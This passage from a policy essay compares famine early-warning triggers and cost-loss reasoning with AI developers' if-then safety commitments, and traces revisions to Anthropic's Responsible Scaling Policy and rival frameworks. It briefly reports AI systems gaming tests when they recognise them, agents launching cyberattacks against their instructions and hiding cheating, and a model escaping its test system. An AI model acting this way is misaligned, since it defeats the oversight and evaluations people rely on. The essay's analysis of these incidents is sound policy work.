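Kenya's emergency payments, African Risk Capacity's policies and the Bangladesh pilot are automatic, although people made many choices in designing them. Liberia has a deadline trigger. An IPC phase is advisory, and so were the "trigger indicators" that USAID encouraged charities to include in their food programmes in the 2000s. Mathys (2007), in *Trigger Indicators and Early Warning and Response Systems*, explains that these were meant to give one to six months' notice of trouble. When an indicator reached its threshold, a charity might assess needs, make plans or ask for emergency food, but USAID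 did not have to provide the food. Charities could choose whether to include the indicators, and 11 of the 16 proposals that Mathys reviewed did.

The Famine Codes combined these kinds of trigger in an unfortunate order. The results of test works were advisory, the government had no deadline for deciding whether to declare a famine, and a declaration automatically imposed heavy duties. Officials therefore had a strong reason to avoid declaring a famine and an easy way to do so. Although it would not have supplied Bengal with grain, requiring the government to decide by a deadline and publish its reasons would have made avoidance harder.

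An automatic trigger is suitable only when its measure tracks the harm closely and the response does little damage if the measure is wrong. A satellite index is good enough to trigger a small cash payment, but few governments would use one to trigger a border closure or commit a tenth of their budget. For responses that large, a deadline trigger at least makes someone accountable for the decision.

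### Whether earlier money helps

Automatic triggers are sometimes wrong, so they are worth using only if early aid does more good than late aid, or does the same good sooner. Researchers have tested this mainly with cash transfers.

In Bangladesh, Pople and colleagues compared households that the World Food Program paid in 2020 with households on the same lists that it could not pay because they had no active account with the chosen company. They surveyed about 9,000 households by phone ten to twelve weeks after the payments. Children had eaten three meals the day before the survey in 84% of the paid households, compared with 80% of the other households. Life satisfaction was 19% higher in the paid households, though still very low, at about 2.4 on a ten-point scale. Paid households were 23% more likely to have moved their livestock to safety before the flood, and they lost somewhat fewer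 animals.

The largest effect comes from a smaller second survey, which asked people five months later to recall the flood. Among unpaid households, 29% said an adult had gone a whole day without food. Paid households were 62% less likely to say so, which implies a rate of about 11%. But adults' diets did not clearly improve, and the payments had no clear effect on remittances or borrowing. An earlier analysis, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), found better adult diets and a smaller reduction in days without food, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

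The study was not a randomised trial. People with working accounts were slightly better educated than their neighbours, and may also have differed in ways the survey missed, though the main welfare results held among people with no schooling. A more basic limit is that the main comparison is between early cash and no cash, so it shows that the money helped but not how much of the benefit came from its arriving early.

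*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of whether the timing of payments matters. The trials assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum either close to a flood or at least a month later. While the later group was still waiting, the early group scored 1.1 points (2.4%) higher on a measure of diet, though this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The early group also scored about 7% lower on the standard index of coping strategies such as skipping meals, and reported less anxiety and depression. Most of the differences disappeared once both groups had been paid.

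Christian and his co-authors regard this as a pure gain, since early recipients ate better for a while and were no worse off afterwards. That seems right if the same families would get the same sum either way. But the trials don't measure what is lost when a forecast is wrong, because both groups were chosen before the flood and the flood did come. An agency that pays on a forecast will sometimes send money to the wrong place. Much of the early cash in Nepal also arrived a few days after the flood's peak, so that trial mostly tested a fast response rather than action before the harm.

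Drought gives families more time to use early money. *The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in Niger that used satellite triggers, found that large payments before the lean season improved welfare more than the usual aid during it. The advantage was gone once the season ended, and the early cash had no discernible effect on livelihoods. *Does Anticipatory Cash Transfers Help?* (Niazi, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that food security gains from a drought payment faded, and that livestock deaths did not clearly fall. But recipients were less likely to move away, and this effect grew from 5 to 12 percentage points between surveys.

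*Findings from a cluster randomised trial of unconditional cash transfers in Niger* (Sibson, Grijalva-Eternod and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier trial in which payments began on set dates rather than in response to a forecast. Poor households received the same total, about £144, starting in either April or June. The April group had better access to food in April and May, but by the end, acute malnutrition among their children was no lower than in the June group. The researchers suspect that malaria and other illness cancelled out the benefit, and they warn against applying the result to periods of severe hunger.

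Early cash therefore seems to help people eat better for weeks or months and, when it arrives before a flood, protect some of what they own. None of the studies in Bangladesh or Nepal, nor the 2015 trial in Niger, measured whether early cash prevents deaths. The case that early aid can avert a famine still depends on less direct evidence, such as the difference between Somalia's crises of 2011 and 2017. According to ISDC's *Cash, Crops and Climate*, researchers are running a trial in Chad, where drought triggers fired in April and May 2026, to test whether adding seeds to the cash helps.

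### When hunger is a weapon

Alex de Waal objects that triggers suit drought but do little where an army is using hunger as a weapon. A besieged town can starve in a year of good rain, so an index of rainfall or vegetation would not detect the famine. Even if a trigger did fire, the money could not get aid past the soldiers. In El Fasher, Sudan, the people who could have ended the famine were enforcing the siege.

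Governments can also block aid in quieter ways. Allison Grossman, a political scientist who interviewed more than 30 people working on emergency aid in Washington and Niger, made a similar argument in 2018 in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog. She was responding to a World Bank plan to predict famines with AI and release money early. She points out that aid agencies need a government's permission to work, which it can withdraw at any time. Better data don't change what the government wants, and an extra set of forecasts lets each side choose the forecast it prefers.

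One reply is that a trigger can respond to signs of war, such as sieges, blocked convoys or sudden displacement, and can release something other than cash. The UN Security Council created a limited trigger of this kind in 2018, when Resolution 2417 condemned starvation as a method of warfare and asked the secretary-general to report swiftly when a conflict threatens to cause famine. The trigger is only advisory, and the famines in Sudan and Gaza show how little it achieves if powerful states disagree. Requiring the Council to vote on humanitarian access within a fixed number of days would at least put each government's position on record.

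Another reply is that the same people often face both war and extreme weather. In *Cash and Cohesion in Crisis*, Weiffen, Baliki and colleagues (2025) studied camps for displaced people in South Sudan, where families received cash at the start of a severe flood. They spent it on stronger shelters, which reduced the flood's damage, and the camps had less theft and conflict. The payments had no substantial effect on household welfare, so the evidence is modest, but it shows that anticipatory aid can reach people in a country at war when nobody blocks it.

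De Waal's objection is convincing for a siege, but it is a weaker reason to avoid triggers altogether, since droughts still ruin millions of people whose governments would accept help. The objection matters for AI because an AI trigger, unlike one based on a river's level, relies on a measurement that a developer can influence to avoid setting it off, just as a government can keep survey teams away.

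### Writing the "then" half of an AI commitment

An if-then commitment for AI can use all three kinds of trigger, but it should specify which kind applies to each promised response. "We will strengthen security" could mean that controls take effect the same day, that a committee will discuss them, or that someone will write a report.

Automatic triggers suit safeguards that are cheap, already built and easy to reverse. These might include keeping fuller logs of what AI systems do, limiting who can copy model weights, and giving outside testers access. The safeguard starts when a test score passes the agreed level, and anyone who wants to remove it must justify doing so. If the score was misleading, the developer has lost some time and convenience.

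A pause in training costs too much for most developers to let a single test score trigger it, so a deadline trigger is more realistic. It needs a rule for what happens if nobody decides, which Liberia's plan lacks. For example, the board might have 14 days from the test result to publish a decision and its reasons, and training would stop on the fifteenth day if it had published nothing. Without such a rule, people who want to continue training benefit from delay. The board could still decide to continue, but it would have to do so publicly.

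Advisory triggers are useful when an indicator is low and a government or another developer may need time to prepare, but they are a poor substitute for the other two kinds of trigger when it is high. Anthropic's response to its own sabotage threshold is mostly reporting, which helps outsiders follow the danger but does not itself reduce it.

The Famine Codes also suggest being careful about how much depends on a single label. OpenAI was willing to rate Astra "Critical" when that meant a delay of a few weeks, but it would have had more reason to settle on "High" if the consequences had been greater. Tying the first safeguards directly to test results, much as Kenya ties payments to an index, would give companies less reason to avoid the "Critical" rating.

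Test results can also miss a real danger, as Malawi's crop model did, and the legal thresholds for training compute already miss some frontier models. A commitment therefore needs to let named people start the response on other strong evidence when the main indicator has not triggered it. They should not be able to block an automatic safeguard in private, because that would bring back the hesitation the trigger was meant to remove.

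Finally, the developer has to pay for the response before the trigger fires. Kenya could pay herders quickly because it had already opened their bank accounts. For an AI developer, the equivalent of build funding is a security system that engineers have already installed and tested, and the equivalent of fuel funding is staff and computing power that managers can't reassign to the next model. If a commitment names neither, the developer will have to ask other people for resources after the trigger fires, as Liberia's vice president would after activating the plan.

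## False alarms, missed alarms and when to act

A trigger can lead to a false alarm, in which someone acts on a warning and the harm does not come, or a missed alarm, in which the harm comes and nobody has acted. A lower trigger produces more false alarms and fewer missed ones, so whoever sets it must decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed alarm.

*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez et al., 2015) calls a false alarm "acting in vain" and seeks a way to choose actions that are worth taking despite that risk. Forecasters have a simple formula for this, the cost-loss rule.

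### The cost-loss rule

Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss if the harm comes and nobody acts, and *e* the share of that loss that acting avoids. Let *p* be the probability of the harm. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting costs *C* for certain, plus the part of the loss that the action can't prevent. Acting is therefore cheaper when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL)

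Suppose that aid costs 1, a food emergency costs 10, and aid avoids half of that loss. The threshold for acting is then a probability of 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 20%. If the probability of an emergency is 30%, the average cost is 3 without aid and 2.5 with it. If the probability is 10%, the average cost is 1 without aid and 1.5 with it.

If an agency follows this rule and acts every time the probability of an emergency is 25%, no emergency will follow three times out of four, but the agency will still be better off overall. A single false alarm is therefore poor evidence that someone made a bad decision.

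The rule also shows why waiting for better evidence can fail. As a drought worsens, *p* rises, but late aid prevents less of the loss, so *e* falls. Once aid can prevent only a tenth of the loss, the threshold for acting rises from 20% to 100%.

### Officials who bear little of the loss

The rule assumes that the same party bears both the cost and the loss. A donor government pays for the aid, but the hunger is in another country. Suppose an official bears the whole cost of acting but only a fifth of the loss. The threshold becomes 1 / (0.2 × 0.5 × 10), or 100%, so this official waits for certainty.

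Bailey argues that officials risk more blame for wasted aid than for late aid. If so, they have another reason to delay, because a payment for a crisis that never came is easy to trace to the person who approved it and could harm that person's career.

Bailey's evidence suggests but does not prove that officials fear blame for waste more than blame for lateness. He cites research on American emergency aid which found that one *New York Times* article increased aid more than 1,500 deaths did, and that larger budget deficits made a grant less likely. Donors also responded much faster to Ethiopia's food crisis in 2003 than in 2000, which Bailey attributes mainly to the country's new importance as an ally after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These findings show that politics affects aid, but they don't show which kind of blame officials fear more. For that, Bailey relies more on interviews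 and on his reading of how aid bureaucracies work.

Volcanoes provide some evidence that officials can be criticized more for a missed alarm than for a false one. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that later reviewers judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although the feared eruption did not follow, while failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari drew lasting criticism. The difference from famine may be that people who live near a volcano, and their relatives, can hold their own officials to account, whereas hungry families in Somalia can't vote out European ministers.

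If so, the incentives can change. Bailey wants campaigners to praise governments that fund early action and criticise those that delay. In the example above, a penalty of 4 for failing to act before a real emergency would lower the official's threshold back to 20%. If the official also expects blame worth 1 for every false alarm, that penalty has to be 8 to get the same threshold.

Incentives can also make a threshold too low. An agency that raises money by issuing warnings, and bears only a fifth of the cost of a response, would favour acting at a probability of 4%. In the Sahel in 2012, FEWS NET expected nothing worse than Phase 3, but the European Commission and at least two large charities spoke of possible famine. The food crisis was real and widespread, but Bailey worries that the stronger language may have drawn attention away from parts of the Horn of Africa that were in Phase 4.

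### Why most alarms about rare events are wrong

Even a good warning system produces many false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose that 2% of districts have a food emergency in a given season. The system detects 80% of real emergencies (its *sensitivity*) and raises no alarm in 95% of safe districts (its *specificity*).

Out of 1,000 districts, 20 have an emergency, and the system catches 16 of them. It also raises false alarms in 49 of the 980 safe districts, or 5%. So 16 of the 65 alarms, about one in four, are correct.

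That is still above the 20% threshold, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile, costing 65 and avoiding losses of 80. If emergencies were half as common, only 14% of alarms would be right, and acting on all of them would cost more than it saved, even with an equally accurate system.

The problem is much worse for very rare events. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* considers testing donated blood for signs of a biological attack. Even if there were one attack a year, a test with 99.9% specificity would produce about 13,900 false alarms a year and fewer than four correct ones.

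Combining signals can reduce false alarms. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* tested ways of predicting COVID-19 outbreaks in American counties. Methods based on a single internet search term gave at least 374 false alarms, while one that combined several sources gave 110.

The best way to combine signals depends on the size of the loss. Suppose the 1,000 districts have two indicators, each as accurate as the one above, with independent errors.

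| When to act | Emergencies caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Net gain if *L* = 10 | Net gain if *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator, used alone | 16 | 49 | 25% | 15 | 735 |
| Both indicators give the alarm | 13 | 2 | 84% | 49 | 625 |
| Either indicator gives the alarm | 19 | 96 | 17% | −19 | 845 |

With the smaller loss, waiting until both indicators signal an emergency is best, even though this misses seven emergencies. With a loss ten times as large, acting when either one does is best, even though five in six alarms are false. But errors are seldom fully independent. A bad survey can distort several hunger indicators at once, and an AI system that recognises when it is being tested can distort several test results.

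### Acting in stages

Famine agencies cope with false alarms partly by starting with low-regret actions, which are worth taking even if the crisis doesn't come. One example is commercial destocking, in which traders buy animals from herders before a drought kills them. If it rains after all, the herder has fewer animals but has been paid for them. Bailey cites a study in southern Ethiopia that put the benefits at 41 times the cost. If that ratio describes a drought that came, destocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of drought is above about 2.4%. Analysts often calculate such ratios after the event, so the ratios can overstate the average benefit of early action across all the years when someone might have tried it.

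Ethiopia's safety net programme is low-regret in another way, because it supports poor households every year and can expand when a drought comes. It has a contingency fund of up to 20% of its budget and a larger reserve. In 2011 the reserve helped meet the temporary needs of 9.6 million people, 6.5 million of whom were already in the programme.

Bailey also recommends releasing money in stages. The first warning would trigger funding for a joint analysis and low-regret actions, and a later event, such as a second failed rainy season, would trigger more.

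Suppose the probability of an emergency after one failed season is 15%, below the 20% threshold. The next rains have a 25% chance of failing too. If they do, the probability of an emergency rises to 60%, and if they don't, the danger is over. A full response costs 1, including 0.2 for preparation. An agency that starts from nothing after the second failure avoids only 20% of the loss instead of half.

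| Plan | Average cost | Average loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond fully now | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Do nothing until the second rains fail | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Prepare now and deliver if the second rains fail | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The staged plan is best because in three cases out of four the agency stops after spending a fifth of the money. The plan therefore needs a stop point, agreed in advance, at which the agency spends no more unless the next condition is met. Without one, staff who have hired trucks and filled warehouses will be tempted to carry on.

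Staging doesn't help if the first stage is itself expensive, or if the next piece of evidence will arrive too late to use.

### Whether people stop listening

A false alarm may do further harm if people take the next warning less seriously. If lost trust adds 1 to the harm from each false alarm, the threshold for acting in the basic example rises from 20% to 33%. Researchers disagree about how strong this "cry wolf" effect is.

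PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a computer. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), 64% of the advice to salt was a false alarm in one version and 68% in another. Participants who received more false alarms trusted the forecasts less and were less likely to follow the advice, though the effect was moderate.

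Contrary to earlier research, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that the actual share of false tornado warnings in a county did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves.

The two results are compatible if false alarms reduce trust only when people notice them. Participants in the experiment saw the result of every warning, while a resident may never learn whether a tornado touched down across the county. Donors and company boards seem closer to the participants, since they receive few warnings, pay for each response and find out what happened. The tornado survey is therefore weak evidence that false alarms won't reduce their trust, though neither study tested people in their position.

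People may also stop responding because responding is hard. *Behavioral Fatigue* cites many reports that people became less willing to evacuate after several false alarms, and suggests that some of them may simply have been exhausted. Making it easier to respond would help these people more than making the forecast more accurate.

The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to limit scepticism by being open about their warnings. According to the volcano paper, trust suffers most when people take an alert as a prediction that something will happen. Fire-danger ratings and the IPC's "risk of famine" statement avoid this by describing a level of risk.

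### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Governments risk making the same two errors with AI. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. Evidence arrives slowly because developers keep much of it private and tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Models also improve from month to month, and a major law usually takes years.

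In July 2026, the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warned that governments may get clear evidence only when it is too late to use it. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The two reports are not entirely independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first report and co-chairs the UN panel.

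Waiting for proof that AI can cause a catastrophe could mean waiting for the catastrophe itself, which nobody should want, as an essay in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, points out. The essay challenges people who call for "evidence-based" policy to name the findings that would justify action, and what that action should be. Anyone who can't may be using the demand for evidence to avoid regulation altogether, much as a reluctant donor asks for another survey during a famine.

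In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described recent incidents, short of catastrophe, in which AI agents launched cyberattacks contrary to their instructions and altered their answers to hide cheating. These incidents don't show how likely a catastrophe is, but they make it harder to argue that the danger is purely theoretical.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, consider the risks of both failing to prepare and regulating badly. The harm could be severe if powerful AI arrives early and nobody has prepared, and the testing capacity and expertise that governments build will still be useful if it arrives late. But poorly designed rules can do harm that is easy to overlook. They can concentrate power in large companies, because small ones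 may not be able to afford to comply. They can also restrict the use of AI for defence and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result.

Rules can also become outdated, as the legal thresholds on training compute have. One reason, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that developers can now improve a model's results by giving it more computing power when it answers, which these thresholds don't measure.

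Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that are useful no matter when powerful AI arrives, such as the ability to test models and track their progress. These are the AI version of low-regret action. The advice is good, but it doesn't settle whether to delay a model or stop training one, which is where people disagree most.

Leaving developers to decide when to act on a warning creates the same problem as leaving famine relief to a distant donor. A developer that delays a model loses customers to its rivals, while much of the harm from releasing it too soon would fall on other people. Its threshold for acting will therefore tend to be higher than society's. But a large developer may support regulation too readily if the rules would hurt its smaller rivals more.

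### A danger with no base rate

Famine forecasters can check their warnings against decades of past seasons. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate what share of warnings about one would be right. Forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'.

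The cost-loss rule is still useful here, because people can agree on an action without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would avoid a fifth of a $1 trillion loss. It is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 0.025%, or one in 4,000, so someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% should both support it. For an equally effective delay that costs $5 billion, the threshold is 2.5%, and only the second person should support it.

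The value of *e* is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that there is still little evidence of how well AI safeguards work in practice. If the delay would avoid only a fiftieth of the loss, the threshold for delaying rises to 25%.

Some parts of the problem do have base rates. Developers can count how often their agents break rules and how often a monitor flags harmless work. They could also run today's tests for dangerous capabilities on older models that have been in public use for years without causing a catastrophe. The share flagged as dangerous would give a rough estimate of the tests' false alarm rate. It is much harder to learn how often the tests miss a real danger, because there are no confirmed cases to check them against.

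### Losses that nobody can undo

The cost-loss rule works best for decisions that people make many times. A donor who misjudges one drought can respond better to the next, but nobody could apply the lessons of an AI catastrophe that killed most of humanity or left people permanently unable to control AI systems.

Irreversible steps call for more caution than reversible ones with the same average harm. A developer that first offers a model to a small group through its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but it can't withdraw weights it has published. If new evidence is likely within a few months, keeping the choice open until then has value beyond any harm avoided.

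Acting can also do permanent damage. If a delay to AI research means that a medicine arrives a year later, people it would have saved will die in that year. A company or government that gains control of AI through emergency rules may refuse to give it up.

This possibility limits how far the size of a catastrophe can justify precaution. Let *q* be the probability that the precaution itself causes a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent. The threshold becomes

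p > C / (eL) + q / e

As *L* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same. If *q* is 1% and the precaution halves the original danger, it is worthwhile only if the probability of that danger is above 2%, however large the loss. Keeping better logs of what AI systems do has a *q* close to zero. Giving one organisation lasting control over all advanced AI might have a *q* well above 1%, so the case for it needs much stronger evidence.

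Lost trust can also be hard to recover. If governments impose a costly pause because they predict a disaster within a year, and none occurs, they may struggle to win support for another pause, even if the first one prevented the disaster. Developers who added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons were less exposed to this problem. They described a risk without predicting an attack, so the absence of an attack did not prove them wrong.

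## Whether AI commitments hold when they become costly

In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards against weapons misuse when it could not rule out the danger. This is the best example so far of a developer keeping an if-then commitment. The safeguards cost money, but the company could still sell its new model. A promise to stop training would cost far more to keep, and Anthropic gave up its promise of that kind in February 2026.

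### The argument in four premises

The case for if-then commitments rests on four premises:

1. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can agree on what to do if it does.
2. Developers can tell when a model has reached the threshold.
3. The promised action will be feasible by then.
4. Developers will keep the promise.

The first premise has held up well. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), counts up to 20 companies that have signed a commitment to write such a policy. But sceptics can sign because they expect never to reach the threshold, and so expect the policy to require little of them. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company would follow the policy if doing so required sacrifices.

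The second premise is harder to defend, since the best models now pass many of the tests that once ruled capabilities out. Karnofsky conceded in his 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. A developer can respond by acting when it can't rule the capability out, as Anthropic did. This triggers its if-then commitments sooner and more often, so more depends on whether it can and will keep them.

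### Whether the promised action is feasible

Some AI companies reach the frontier of research with fewer than 30 employees. One such company told Painter that, to meet the requirements, it might have to halt its research and move its whole team to security work. Large companies can spend more on security, but experts disagree about whether any company can keep a determined state from stealing its model weights, or for how long. If AI systems can automate AI research, a developer may also need to show that the systems are under control or share its aims. Painter warned that showing this might not be technically possible yet.

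One reply is that the commitment makes the safeguard more feasible. Painter has seen these policies lead companies to hire more people for security and safety, because managers realise that unfinished safeguards could delay the next model. This worked for Anthropic's filters and its protection against ordinary thieves, which were ready when the company needed them.

Committing in advance has worked less well for the hardest safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that any developer whose models can automate research make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is to fund and complete "moonshot" security research projects, which might not achieve that level of security.

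Doubts about the third premise make the fourth more important, because a developer without a ready safeguard has to wait, and waiting is the most expensive thing it can promise to do.

### Why a sincere promise can fail when it comes due

A developer that promises to pause at some threshold gains goodwill from recruits and regulators early, but it bears the losses from pausing only if it reaches the threshold. Suppose the goodwill is worth 2 and a pause would mean a loss of 10. If the developer sees a 10% chance of reaching the threshold, the expected loss is 1, so the promise is worth making and the developer can make it sincerely. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer has already had the goodwill, and keeping the promise means a certain loss of 10. If breaking it would mean a loss of only 4 in trust, the developer has a strong reason to find fault with the promise.

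In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". The same recruits can leave if they think Anthropic has broken its word, which gives the company more reason to keep it.

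Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, and its pause does less good because the rivals keep going. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two equal developers.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 5 | −9 |
| Developer continues | 7 | 0 |

The developer does better by continuing whether or not the rival pauses, and the same is true for the rival. So both continue and each gets 0, though each would have got 5 if both had paused.

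Small changes to these numbers can change which choice is better. If continuing while the rival pauses were worth 3 instead of 7, each developer would prefer to pause as long as it was confident that the other would. A conditional promise ("we will pause if you do") could then work, provided each could check on the other. With the original numbers, only an outside penalty for continuing would make pausing the better choice. A penalty above 2 would be enough if the rival pauses, and a penalty above 9 would be enough whatever the rival does.

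Donors' promises to respond early to hunger fail for some of the same reasons as AI commitments. Shame over Somalia's 2011 famine made donors quicker to pay, but it had faded by 2026. Donors promised Somalia help that year without naming a sum, so nobody can show that they broke the promise.

The comparison with famine donors has limits. When one donor fails to pay, other donors' money is needed even more, but when one AI developer refuses to pause, other developers' pauses achieve less. Both donors and developers may be tempted to leave the work to others, but developers also have to fear being overtaken. AI commitments are therefore probably more likely to collapse together. On the other hand, an AI company's staff would suffer from an AI catastrophe too, whereas officials in donor countries don't go hungry during a drought in Somalia.

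### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

| Version | Main promise or change | Anthropic's reason |
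|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards; tests every three months | To set an example that others could adapt |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months; the ability to copy itself and survive alone no longer triggers stronger safeguards; new threshold for AI research | Frequent testing led to rushed work; that ability, at the level first set, did not need the stronger safeguards |
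| 2.1, March 2025 | Extra thresholds for weapons and research; no more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main weapons danger came from large numbers of users |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to stop gives way to company plans, recommendations for the industry and regular risk reports | One developer's pause might not make the world safer |
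| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Clearer research threshold; the company's trustees can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | Readers found gaps, and the threshold proved hard to define |

The early changes were small. In its first-year review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left some basic techniques out of other tests, and had not designed the tests in one area to leave the promised safety margin. It judged that these lapses had created little risk, which is plausible. But it responded to the late tests by doubling the interval between tests, and to the missing margin by no longer requiring a specific one.

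The timing of the 2025 changes looks worse. In March, two months before it first applied its third safety level, Anthropic stopped promising to define the next level's tests. It then narrowed the third level's security standard eight days before applying it. Its stated reasons are reasonable, and it kept its main promise to have safeguards in place. Still, a company that finds good reasons to relax a requirement just before it takes effect may not have weighed them neutrally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

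Version 3.0 was a much larger change. Anthropic justified it by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026).

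The payoffs above make this a strong argument, but Anthropic wrote in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" and that it wanted to prepare for it. It therefore gave up the promise before a rival's behaviour had forced it to choose. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for AI research. Crossing that threshold required a written case about the model's risks rather than an automatic pause, so the new policy didn't cancel a pause that was already due. However, it removed the promise while the higher thresholds were getting closer.

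Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledges that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

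Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for revisable promises, comparing them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. Waiting for a rigorous standard could take decades. This is a good reason to correct a badly chosen test but a weaker reason to remove the promised action, because the purpose of an early promise is to limit the company's choices once the action becomes expensive.

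GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It also notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself.

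### What developers promise if a rival moves first

Karnofsky's 2024 primer suggested adding an "escape clause" to voluntary commitments, under which a developer may stop complying if someone who does not follow similar rules is close to building a more capable model. METR's original proposal attached duties to such a clause. Painter describes a developer that continues past its own limit but tells the authorities that the risk from AI is now intolerably high, asks the government to step in, and explains the danger to its staff and the public.

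OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework says the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The conditions are fairly strict. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that its change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The minimum level of protection under this last condition therefore depends on the safeguards of the least careful developer.

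Google DeepMind has kept more discretion. In 2024 it wrote that if a model reached its warning level before safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols". Since 2025, it has stated in its framework that some safeguards are much less effective unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what others do. The company doesn't have to confirm that a particular rival has moved first, or announce that it is relaxing a safeguard for that reason.

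Anthropic's current policy instead lists situations in which the company will delay, all of which involve models that have crossed its research threshold. The company will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only until its own safeguards match theirs.

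These conditions cover a race with a clear leader and a race in which every company is careful. The most likely race has several companies close together, at least one of them careless, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. Two of the three companies have made their restraint depend in some form on rivals' safeguards, and OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if one rival moves first. A single careless developer could therefore lead all three companies to loosen their policies.

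Anthropic also remains somewhat accountable in cases its promises don't cover. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other companies create, its board and its independent trustees must both approve the risk report. It must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to seek regulation.

### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026, which is better evidence of whether their commitments hold than their written policies are. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August only after an unreleased model escaped its test system. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI gave up training time and computing power, but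 it was rewriting its safety framework at the same time.

Anthropic slowed down without a public incident prompting it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The delay could grow if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

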